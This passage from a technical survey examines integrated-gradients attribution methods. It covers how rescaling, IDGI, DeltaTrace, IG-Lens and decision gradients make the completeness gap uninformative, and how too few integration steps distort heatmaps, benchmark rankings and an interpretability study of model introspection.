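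On a path with positions $\alpha_0 = 0 < \alpha_1 < \ldots < \alpha_m = 1$, let $s_{k,i}$ be the share of step $k$ that goes to feature $i$. The attribution of that feature is

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{m} s_{k,i}\,\big(\varphi(\alpha_k) - \varphi(\alpha_{k-1})\big).$$

If the shares in every step add up to 1, then

$$\sum_i A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \big(\varphi(\alpha_k) - \varphi(\alpha_{k-1})\big) = \varphi(1) - \varphi(0) = F(x) - F(x').$$

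Every intermediate output appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes. The proof doesn't require the shares to be sensible, so random numbers that add up to 1 would also give a gap of zero, even with a single step. Feng and colleagues proved that the gap equals the quadrature error for ordinary sums, but that equality doesn't hold here, so the gap no longer tests convergence.

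### Rescaling

The simplest such method treats the whole path as one step. It computes ordinary attributions and multiplies them all by

$$\frac{F(x) - F(x')}{\sum_i \widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i(x)}.$$

For $F = x_1 + x_2^4$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$, the exact attributions are 1 and 1. The right-endpoint rule with one step uses the gradient at the input, $(1, 4)$, so its attributions total 5 instead of 2. Multiplying them by 2/5 corrects the total but changes the attributions to 0.4 and 1.6. The attribution of $x_1$, which was exact before, is now 60% too small.

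Rescaling works well if every feature has the same relative error. For example, it fully corrects the error from Alibi's trapezoid weights on a linear model. For a one-layer network, rescaling gradient times input gives the exact attributions in closed form, provided the gradient is not zero.

Rescaling distorts attributions most when the positive and negative ones nearly cancel. For $F = x_1^4 - 0.99\,x_2$, the right-endpoint rule with 50 steps gives 1.0404 and −0.99, while the exact values are 1 and −0.99. The computed total is 0.0504 and the true total is 0.01, so rescaling shrinks the attributions to 0.206 and −0.196. This turns a 4% error in one attribution into an error of about 80% in both. If the computed total has the wrong sign, rescaling reverses the sign of every attribution.

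As $m$ grows, the rescaling factor approaches 1 (unless the true total is zero), so rescaled attributions still converge to integrated gradients. Papers should report the gap before rescaling, which remains informative. *Causal Integrated Gradients* states that it applies no normalisation afterwards, so its published gaps are informative too.

Another method rescales each step's attributions separately to match the measured change in output over that step. With four right-endpoint steps, this gives 0.819 and 1.181 for $x_1 + x_2^4$, slightly better than the 0.780 and 1.220 from a single factor. The method becomes unstable where the output is flat but the features' gradients are large and cancel, because the step's scaling factor then has a denominator near zero.

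### IDGI and the "noise" in a step

Yang, Wang and Bilgic proposed another division in *IDGI* (2023), short for important direction gradient integration. Their aim was less noisy heatmaps. For the step from $\alpha_k$ to $\alpha_{k+1}$, the algorithm does the following:

1. Measure the change in output, $d = \varphi(\alpha_{k+1}) - \varphi(\alpha_k)$.
2. Compute the gradient at $\alpha_k$, with components $\partial_i F$.
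3. Add $d\,(\partial_i F)^2 / \sum_j (\partial_j F)^2$ to the attribution of feature $i$.

Yang and colleagues justify the squares by splitting the step's displacement into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. To first order, the perpendicular part does not change the output, but it adds positive and negative amounts to the individual attributions, which cancel in the total. They regard these amounts as noise, so IDGI drops them and moves only along the gradient, far enough to produce the change $d$.

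With $F = x_1^3 x_2$ and the path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, the gradient is $\alpha^3(3, 1)$. The displacement in each step is proportional to $(1, 1)$, which splits into $(1.2, 0.4)$ along the gradient and $(-0.2, 0.6)$ at right angles to it. Multiplying by the gradient components 3 and 1 gives

$$\underbrace{(3,\ 1)}_{\text{ordinary step}} = \underbrace{(3.6,\ 0.4)}_{\text{kept by IDGI}} + \underbrace{(-0.6,\ 0.6)}_{\text{"noise"}}.$$

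IDGI therefore divides every change 9 to 1, and its attributions converge to 0.9 and 0.1, whereas the exact integrated gradients are 0.75 and 0.25. This polynomial has a smooth gradient, so "noise" is a poor name for the part IDGI discards. That part makes a feature's credit depend on how far the feature moved.

In the limit of many steps, IDGI computes

$$\int_0^1 \frac{(\partial_i F)^2}{\sum_j (\partial_j F)^2}\,\varphi'(\alpha)\,d\alpha,$$

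which is a different attribution from integrated gradients and not a better approximation to it. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ no longer appears separately, and this has odd consequences. For $F = x_1 x_2$ with baseline $(0, 1)$ and input $(1, 1)$, only $x_1$ changes, yet IDGI gives $x_2$ about 0.215 of the total of 1. Some users may welcome credit for black pixels against a black baseline, but such a pixel did not change, so it cannot have caused the change in output that the method divides.

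Squaring also removes the sign of each gradient. For $F = x_1 - x_2/2$, with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones, integrated gradients gives 1 and −0.5, while IDGI gives 0.4 and 0.1. The second feature lowers the output, but IDGI gives it positive credit. In any step where the output rises, IDGI cannot give a feature negative credit.

This example also shows that IDGI is not linear. Explained separately, $x_1$ and $-x_2/2$ get 1 and −0.5, and a linear method would give the same values for their sum. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem that methods which integrate gradients along a path always satisfy linearity, so IDGI is not such a method. IDGI's attributions also depend on the units of the inputs. If $x_2$ in $x_1^3 x_2$ is a length and someone records it in millimetres instead of centimetres, its share falls from 10% to 0.1%. Pixels share a scale, so this is mainly a problem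 for tabular data.

Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, reproduced the IDGI experiments and found that its heatmap scores depend more on the step count than those of ordinary integrated gradients. They trace this to a first-order Taylor approximation in the derivation. Because of that approximation, the move along the gradient reaches the next output value only if the step is small. With two steps on $x_1^3 x_2$, the second move starts at $(0.5, 0.5)$ and should reach an output of 1, but it lands at $(2.75, 1.25)$, where the output is about 26. The attributions still add up exactly, because the algorithm divides the measured change in output among the features and never evaluates the model at the landing point.

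The table shows how this looks for $F = x_1 + x_2^4$, where the true total is 2.

| Steps $m$ | Right-endpoint rule | The same, rescaled | IDGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4 | 0.400, 1.600 | 2, 0 |
| 4 | 1, 1.563 | 0.780, 1.220 | 1.207, 0.793 |
| 8 | 1, 1.266 | 0.883, 1.117 | 1.043, 0.957 |
| Limit | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.905, 1.095 |

Every pair in the last two columns adds up to 2, although the attributions change a lot with the step count. IDGI's attributions also pass close to 1 and 1 before converging to a different limit, so at some step counts they would look almost converged when compared with exact integrated gradients.

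The gap can be nonzero if the gradient at the start of a step is exactly zero, because the formula then divides zero by zero. This happens in the first step for $x_1^3 x_2$. Code that skips this step omits its change in output, which is $1/m^4$.

Entropy-regularised shares belong to the same family. One way to construct them is to choose the shares in each step that maximise

$$\sum_i s_i \log\,(\partial_i F)^2 \;-\; \tau \sum_i s_i \log s_i, \qquad \sum_i s_i = 1.$$

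The first term shifts the shares toward steep features, and the second, the entropy of the shares multiplied by a constant $\tau$, evens them out. The solution makes $s_i$ proportional to $|\partial_i F|^{2/\tau}$, which gives IDGI's shares when $\tau = 1$. For $x_1^3 x_2$, $\tau = 1/2$ gives 0.988 and 0.012, $\tau = 2$ gives 0.75 and 0.25, and a very large $\tau$ approaches an even split. Setting $\tau = 2$ reproduces integrated gradients here only because both features move equally far and both raise the output. The gap is zero for all of these values, so it can't be used to choose $\tau$.

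### Secant slopes

Some methods divide the change in output inside the network, so they need no steps along the path. DeepLIFT, an early example, was designed for completeness, according to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Its Rescale rule replaces the derivative of each activation function with a secant slope, which is the change in the function's output between the baseline and the actual input, divided by the change in the function's own input.

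Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, extend the idea to the attention and memory operations of language models. They score a fixed response twice, once with the original prompt and once with the chosen prompt tokens replaced by end-of-sequence tokens. A single backward pass then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among those tokens. Where two quantities $a$ and $b$ multiply each other and both change, the method uses their averages over the two runs:

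$$\Delta(ab) = \bar a\,\Delta b + \bar b\,\Delta a.$$

The rules split the change in each operation's output exactly among its inputs, so the attributions add up to the total change in the function's output. But the attributions depend on how the program arranges the calculation. For example, a program can compute $x_1^3 x_2$ by cubing $x_1$ and then multiplying by $x_2$. When both inputs go from 0 to 1, the rules give each feature ½. If the program instead starts with $x_2$ and multiplies by $x_1$ three times, the rules give ⅞ to $x_1$ and ⅛ to $x_2$. Integrated gradients gives ¾ to $x_1$ and ¼ to $x_2$ for both programs, because it depends only on the function.

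Since the total is correct by construction, DeltaTrace has to be judged by other tests. Liang and colleagues tested it on the language model Qwen3-8B by removing highly ranked tokens and measuring how the response's score fell. DeltaTrace did best of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks by one of their two measures.

### IG-Lens

*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) assigns attributions to whole transformer layers instead of input features. A transformer keeps a vector called the hidden state at each token position, and every layer updates it. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation, output matrix and softmax directly to an intermediate hidden state, which gives a probability for the next token as if the model had stopped at that layer.

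The path in IG-Lens starts at an average hidden state and runs in straight segments through the hidden states after a chosen set of layers. Each segment's attribution goes to the layer at its end. Integrating the readout's gradient along a segment and summing over the hidden state's components gives the change in probability across that segment. Nguyen's default method estimates this integral by dividing the segment into $m$ steps and adding up the measured changes.

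Nguyen states that the step count then no longer affects accuracy. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the results with 4 and 64 steps were identical up to rounding, while a gradient-based sum had a gap of order $1/m$. The claim is correct, but the test could hardly have failed, because all the intermediate outputs cancel. One step gives the same answer as 64, so interpolation is unnecessary. A layer's attribution is its logit-lens probability minus that of the previous chosen layer.

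In one example, the model outputs Hanoi as the capital of Vietnam. For the word piece "anoi", the segment ending at layer 12 gets 0.025, and layers 13 to 16 get 0.015, 0.180, 0.190 and 0.59. If layer 15 were left out, its share would go to layer 16, which would then get 0.78. Nguyen acknowledges that the scores depend on which layers are chosen and that the method ignores a layer's influence through the layers above it.

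The step count doesn't matter because each segment has only one recipient, which receives the full difference between the outputs at the segment's two endpoints. When many features change during the same step, the endpoint outputs determine only the total of their attributions. How that total is divided depends on gradients that vary within the step, and capturing that variation requires more or better-placed nodes. Nguyen describes IG-Lens as an application of IDGI's principle, but gives IDGI's shares as gradient times displacement, which is the step-by-step rescaling above. The IDGI algorithm uses squared gradients instead. This difference has no effect when there is a single recipient, because its share is 1 under either rule.

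### The total of integrated decision gradients

Integrated decision gradients, the method of Walker and colleagues, does not divide up the output's change but weights each gradient by it:

$$\mathrm{IDG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,\varphi'(\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

The chain rule gives the total:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IDG}_i(x) = \int_0^1 \varphi'(\alpha)^2\,d\alpha.$$

For $x_1^3 x_2$, $\varphi'(\alpha) = 4\alpha^3$, so the attributions are 12/7 and 4/7. They sum to 16/7, or about 2.29, although the output rises by only 1. The total cannot be negative even if the output falls, and doubling the model's score quadruples the total. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the total is at least $(F(x) - F(x'))^2$, with equality only when the output changes at a constant rate. A logit that rises by 10 at a constant rate therefore gives attributions that sum to 100.

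Walker and colleagues nevertheless write that their method has the same axiomatic properties as integrated gradients, including completeness, if the path is monotone and the output never decreases along it. The example meets both conditions, so the claim is false. In their proof, they change the variable of integration from $\alpha$ to the output value $\beta = \varphi(\alpha)$ and conclude that the result is a path integral. But they keep the old rate of change for feature $i$, $x_i - x'_i$, when the rate with respect to $\beta$ is $(x_i - x'_i)/\varphi'(\alpha)$. With the correct rate, the factor $\varphi'$ cancels and the result is ordinary integrated gradients.

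Decision gradients is a case of the path weighting that Kamalov and colleagues study, with weight $g = \varphi'$. They write that such a method is complete only if the weight is 1 wherever the output changes, but the effects of weights above and below 1 can cancel. For example, if the output rises at a constant rate, a weight of $2\alpha$ also gives the correct total.

### Checks that still work

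A zero gap can still reveal programming errors, such as a skipped step or a mismatched baseline. Convergence needs other checks.

| Method | Converges to | Usable convergence check |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled integrated gradients | Integrated gradients | Gap before rescaling; change in each attribution when $m$ doubles |
| IDGI and entropy-regularised shares | Their own limits | Change in each attribution when $m$ doubles |
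| DeltaTrace | No step count | None needed |
| IG-Lens | Already exact at $m = 1$ | None needed |
| Integrated decision gradients | Its own limit | Sum compared with $\int \varphi'^2$; change in each attribution when $m$ doubles |

Lucatelli and colleagues use Pearson correlation for the doubling check. Multiplying all attributions by a positive constant does not change this correlation, so rescaling cannot improve it, but it also misses errors in overall size. The relative distance between the two sets of attributions detects those errors. The right reference for IDGI is IDGI run with a very large number of steps, rather than exact integrated gradients.

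The total for decision gradients is easy to estimate from forward passes alone, by dividing the path into intervals, squaring the output change in each, dividing by the interval's length and adding up the results. The estimate never exceeds the true integral, and splitting an interval never lowers the estimate. For $x_1^3 x_2$, it is 2.141 with four equal intervals and 2.249 with eight, and it approaches the true value of 2.286 as the intervals shrink. As with the ordinary gap, attributions can match the total and still contain errors that cancel between features.

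Some methods' attributions should add up to a different total because their path has different endpoints. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026), each feature starts as the distribution of its values in the data and narrows to a distribution around its observed value. The attributions should add up to the change in the model's response between those two states. Each feature's attribution must include the effects of changes in both its mean and its variance, and omitting either would leave a completeness gap.

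Methods that sample the order in which inputs switch from old to new values need a statistical check. The attributions from each sampled order add up to the exact total, so their averages do too, but each input's average still depends on which orders were sampled. Mei and Lin recommend computing a standard error for each input's attribution and sampling more orders until it falls below a threshold fixed in advance. Kernel SHAP estimates attributions by regression on forecasts made with random combinations of old and new inputs, and it constrains the attributions to add up to the correct total. For that method, Mei and Lin suggest repeating the sampling to see how much the attributions vary.

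## What too few steps do to heatmaps and to the findings drawn from them

Most people who apply integrated gradients to images see the attributions only as a heatmap. The program that draws the heatmap first transforms the values, so an integration error can look larger or smaller than it is, or disappear.

### From attribution to brightness

Take an image of four pixels. Each goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input and affects the output independently of the others. The right-endpoint rule gives these attributions:

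| Pixel | Gradient along the path | 4 steps | 16 steps | 64 steps | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 throughout | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 8 up to α = 0.1, then 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| C | 0 up to α = 0.9, then 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| D | 8 up to α = 0.1, then −0.5 | −0.50 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

With four steps, all the nodes lie beyond α = 0.1, so the sum includes no gradients from before that point. Pixel B should rank first but gets zero attribution, C's attribution is two and a half times too large, and D's has the wrong sign. With 64 steps the ranking is correct, although D's attribution is still 15% too small.

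A typical program then takes absolute values and divides them by the largest, so that brightness runs from 0 to 1. The exact attributions give A, B, C and D brightnesses of 0.63, 1, 0.50 and 0.44. The four-step attributions give 0.50, 0, 1 and 0.50. Pixel A gets darker even though its four-step attribution is exact, because the error in C changed the scale. Pixel D looks about right because taking the absolute value removes its wrong sign.

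An error that multiplies every attribution by the same positive factor doesn't change a heatmap normalized per image, because the normalization divides the factor out. For instance, Alibi's trapezoid weights would give incorrect attributions on a linear model, but the heatmap would still be correct. The error would show only on a fixed brightness scale, such as one shared by several images.

Taking absolute values can also make errors brighten the background of a heatmap. If the background pixels have exact attributions of zero and normally distributed errors with mean zero, the absolute values of those errors average 0.8 standard deviations. The same thing can happen within a pixel when a program adds up the absolute values of its three colour channels. If the exact channel attributions are 0.2, 0 and −0.1, and the computed ones are 0.3, 0 and −0.2, the signed sum is 0.1 in both cases, but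 the sum of absolute values rises from 0.3 to 0.5.

Many programs clip the brightest 1% of pixels to full brightness, about 500 in a 224 by 224 image. This stops a few inflated values from darkening everything else, as C did to A. But it also hides any errors among the clipped pixels and doesn't help if more than 1% of the pixels have inflated values.

Smoothing a heatmap by averaging over a 5 by 5 window cuts errors that are independent between pixels to a fifth, but only if the program averages the signed attributions before taking absolute values. Smoothing does less for errors that neighbouring pixels share, which are likely because all pixels use the same integration nodes.

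Smoothing can also erase real detail. Kapishnikov and colleagues scored heatmaps by how well they matched human annotations of where the relevant object or lesion was, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. They tested SmoothGrad, which averages heatmaps over copies of the image with added random noise. It raised the score of integrated gradients from 0.655 to 0.773 for ImageNet photographs and an Inception classifier, but lowered it from 0.833 to 0.637 for 165 retina photographs used to diagnose diabetic eye disease. The researchers suggest that sparser attributions may suit the retina images better.

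### Insertion scores at different step counts

Researchers often judge heatmaps by the insertion score. The insertion test restores pixels in order of attribution, so only the order of the attributions affects the score. Replacing every attribution with its rank would leave the score unchanged, however far the ranks were from the exact integrals. Whether a change in order improves the score depends on how the model's output changes as the pixels are restored, so a less accurate heatmap can score higher, as Left IG did.

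Swain and Singhi acknowledge that the insertion score does not measure distance from the exact integral. They use it because they assume that integration errors add noise, so exact attributions will generally score better. RiemannOpt, their method for placing nodes, raised insertion scores by up to 20% on InceptionV3. Heatmaps improved noticeably for Blur IG and ordinary integrated gradients but looked much the same for Guided IG. In one example for ordinary integrated gradients, the speckle around a spoonbill faded.

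Singhi and Kumari kept the nodes evenly spaced and varied their number. They used InceptionV3 and the ImageNet validation photographs it classified correctly, with a black baseline for ordinary integrated gradients. The table gives their insertion scores. The eight-step figures come from subtracting the differences they report between 8 and 128 steps.

| Steps | Integrated gradients | With IDGI | Blur IG | With IDGI |
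|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.111 | 0.195 | 0.098 | 0.297 |
| 32 | 0.129 | 0.382 | 0.097 | 0.341 |
| 64 | 0.133 | 0.409 | 0.100 | 0.360 |
| 128 | 0.135 | 0.419 | 0.102 | 0.379 |

Singhi and Kumari conclude that each additional step beyond about 32 adds little. That is fair for ordinary integrated gradients on this classifier, where going from 8 to 32 steps adds 0.018 to the score and going from 32 to 128 adds only 0.006.

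But the attributions had not converged at 32 steps. Between 32 and 128 steps, Swain and Singhi's average relative gap for InceptionV3 shrank by 82%, while the insertion score rose by only 5%. The order of the pixels may settle early, or the test may be too coarse to detect the later changes. Either way, a flat insertion score is poor evidence that the integral is accurate.

The limit of 32 steps also doesn't carry over to every classifier. Eight of the ten that Singhi and Kumari tested gained between 2% and 7% in insertion score from 32 to 128 steps with ordinary integrated gradients, but ResNet-101 gained 11% and ResNet-152 12%. For these two, the score rose more from 64 to 128 steps than from 32 to 64, so the gains had not begun to level off.

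### Rankings of methods that depend on the step count

Papers on attribution usually compare methods at a single step count, but the choice of count can reverse the ranking. In the table above, IDGI scores much better on Blur IG's path than on the straight path with eight steps (0.297 against 0.195), but the straight path is ahead with 32.

A smaller reversal occurs on ResNet-152 with another test, the accuracy information curve. This test reveals an image's highest-ranked regions first and tracks the classifier's accuracy as more information becomes visible. In the version that measures information by structural similarity, ordinary integrated gradients scores higher than IDGI with 64 steps (0.255 against 0.240) but lower with 128 (0.262 against 0.267).

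The step count may account for part of a failed replication. Singhi and Kumari confirmed most of the improvements claimed for IDGI, but found that IDGI lowered Blur IG's insertion score on three models. They noticed that all the models with such anomalies have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and suggested that these might interfere with IDGI. Their results at lower step counts suggest that the number of steps may also be a cause. The table shows how far Blur IG's score fell when they added IDGI.

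| Model | 32 steps | 64 steps | 128 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.007 |

The original experiments in *IDGI* used 200 steps, and little of the shortfall would remain at that count if the trend continued. When the accuracy information curve uses normalized entropy to measure information instead, the shortfall also shrinks, but it is still between 0.030 and 0.039 at 128 steps. So the step count probably explains only part of the disagreement. The two teams also used different trained models, one TensorFlow's and the other PyTorch's.

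### Speckle that more steps do not remove

Heatmaps from integrated gradients often have bright specks scattered across the background. Kapishnikov and colleagues list three proposed explanations: approximating the integral with a finite sum, the choice of baseline, and the high curvature of the model's output. Their own measurements point to the shape of the output. On the straight path, the gradient was about ten times as large as its component along the path, so most of it pointed in directions that barely affected the total. The gradients at different positions also resembled one another, so these contributions did not cancel over the path as random ones would, and irrelevant pixels accumulated attributions.

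This speckle is part of the exact integral. A simple model shows how integration error adds to it. Divide the path into $n$ equal stretches, and suppose that a background pixel's integrand has an independent random value in each, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The exact attribution is the average of $n$ values. With $m$ nodes in $m$ different stretches, the computed attribution is the average of only $m$ values. Their typical sizes are therefore

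$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n} \quad \text{(exact)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m} \quad \text{(computed, } m \le n\text{)}.$$

With $n = 400$, the speckle shrinks from $0.2\sigma$ at 25 steps to $0.1\sigma$ at 100 and $0.05\sigma$ at 400, after which it stays the same. The heatmap at 25 steps is therefore four times as speckled as the exact one. If the gradient stays similar over long stretches, so that $n$ is only 16, the exact speckle is $0.25\sigma$. A sum with 16 steps already reaches that level, and more steps would not reduce it. The resemblance between gradients that Kapishnikov and colleagues measured suggests that a good deal of real speckle would likewise remain with more steps. The saturated stretches that Miglani and colleagues measured also add to the exact speckle, because the gradients there stay large.

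To separate the two sources of speckle in an image's heatmap, one can compute the attributions with $m$ steps and again with, say, $8m$, then subtract one set from the other before taking absolute values or clipping. The difference is roughly the integration error at $m$ steps. Speckle that appears at both step counts and remains as $m$ grows further comes from the model, the baseline or the path.

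Results from other noise-reduction methods also suggest that integration error is often the smaller problem at high step counts. Kapishnikov and colleagues used 200 steps when they compared heatmaps with human annotations. In addition to the improvement from SmoothGrad, Guided IG raised the score for the Inception classifier from 0.655 to 0.712, and XRAI, which adds up attributions within segments of the image, raised it to 0.765. Swain and Singhi's average gap was already below 7% at 128 steps, although for a later version of Inception, so improvements this large at 200 steps probably come mostly from suppressing speckle that the exact integral contains. *IDGI* also acknowledges numerical error but does not address it.

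Another test by Kapishnikov and colleagues measures a mix of integration error and the effect of the path. They followed paths from an image through two random points and back to the image. The same loop in reverse cancels the attributions, so they argue that the correct attribution is zero for every pixel. For Inception, the mean squared attribution was $5.9 \times 10^{-7}$ with straight segments and $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ with Guided IG. Exact integration makes the attributions around a loop sum to zero over all pixels, but individual attributions can still be non-zero because they depend on the path. The sum, unlike the mean square, would therefore isolate the integration error in the total.

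Guided IG is unstable in a different way. Singhi and Kumari saw stark differences between the heatmaps it produced for the same images on a GPU and on a CPU. The method moves the pixels with the smallest gradients first, so a tiny rounding difference can probably change which pixels move and therefore the path the calculation follows. Adding steps to both runs would not necessarily make their heatmaps match.

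### A finding that needed four steps

Researchers also use integrated gradients to draw conclusions without looking at a heatmap. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, applied it to study whether a language model uses the same computation to describe its decisions as it does to make them.

Researchers trained Qwen3-32B to choose between products, such as two washing machines, on behalf of fictitious characters. Each character had hidden preferences, for example a weight for noise and another for price. Training never stated these weights, but the researchers later asked the model to report them. Models built on an early training checkpoint chose well but reported the weights inaccurately. Models built on a later checkpoint did both well.

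For 32 pairs of such models, Atkinson and colleagues studied adapters, small sets of added weights that held one character's preferences. Their path scaled all of the adapter's contributions together from zero to full strength. Integrated gradients attributed the resulting change in the model's predictions to the adapter's components, once for the decision task and once for the self-report task. If the model uses the same components for both tasks, the two lists of attributions should have a high cosine similarity. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

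The main analysis used seven steps of the midpoint rule, and Atkinson and colleagues repeated it with fewer:

| Steps | Difference in similarity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.22 to 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.18 to 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 0.16 to 0.36 |

With one step, the interval includes zero, so the study might have reported no clear difference. Two and three steps give nearly the same result, and someone who stopped there because the result looked stable would have underestimated the seven-step difference by more than half. Errors that rescale a whole list of attributions don't affect cosine similarity, so the jump at four steps must come from errors that change the components' relative sizes or signs. The gradient may change quickly near one end of the path, since going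 from three to four steps moves the first node from 0.167 to 0.125.

Atkinson and colleagues conclude that the estimate stabilises by four steps. That is a reasonable conclusion about whether a difference exists, but the size of the difference is less settled because it falls at every further step count. The intervals can't resolve this because they describe variation between models, and all the models at a given step count share the same nodes. Running 14 and 28 steps would give a better idea of the limit.

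A completeness check would also take little compute here. The researchers attribute a measure of how far the partly adapted model's predictions differ from those of the fully adapted one. This measure is zero at the end of the path, so the attributions should add up to minus its value at the start. Computing that value takes one more forward pass for each input.

A separate experiment gives the broader conclusion some support that doesn't depend on the integral. Atkinson and colleagues switched on only some of the adapter's weight matrices and measured how much of its effect returned. Even when they chose the matrices at random, more of the effect returned in the accurate reporters. This fits the idea that those models share more weights between the two tasks.

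### The switch to the trapezoid rule

After measuring integration errors on CIFAR10, Sotoudeh and Thakur showed their results to the developers of integrated gradients, who agreed to adopt the trapezoid rule. Sotoudeh and Thakur's later paper, *SyReNN*, reports that the official code was then changed to use it. This account relies on their statements, because the official repository's README doesn't specify a summation rule.

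The four-pixel example shows what such a switch can do when there are few steps. With four steps, the trapezoid rule gives A, B, C and D attributions of 0.50, 1.00, 0.50 and 0.56. Pixel B is now the brightest, as it should be, and D has the right sign, though it is still 61% too large. This takes one more gradient than the right-endpoint rule. For each feature, the trapezoid and endpoint results differ by

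$$\frac{|g(1) - g(0)|}{2m},$$

where $g$ is the feature's integrand. At a few hundred steps, the switch therefore changes most heatmaps very little.

Other software also uses the trapezoid rule. The Keras tutorial *Model interpretability with Integrated Gradients* applies it to image classifiers, and DEEL-AI's explanation library uses it instead of a left Riemann sum, according to its documentation. Because the official code changed, readers can't tell which summation rule a paper used if it cites that code without a version or date.

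### How many published results are affected

No one knows what share of published heatmaps and findings too few steps have distorted. The CIFAR10 errors can't be used to estimate it, because they concern only three small networks and a loose stopping criterion. Singhi and Kumari's replication can't be used either, because it went up to only 128 steps and so can't show whether the 200 steps in the original experiments were enough.

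An audit would have to sample papers and recompute their attributions with the original model, baseline, output and integration rule, first at the published step count and then at much higher ones. It would also have to compare the attributions before any clipping or smoothing and check whether each paper's conclusion still held. Singhi and Kumari needed about nine hours on a single V100 GPU to explain 33,000 to 39,000 images with 128 steps. At that speed, 300 images with 1,024 steps would take roughly 40 minutes per image classifier. Recovering the original settings could well take longer than the computation, since many papers leave out the integration rule and the completeness gap.
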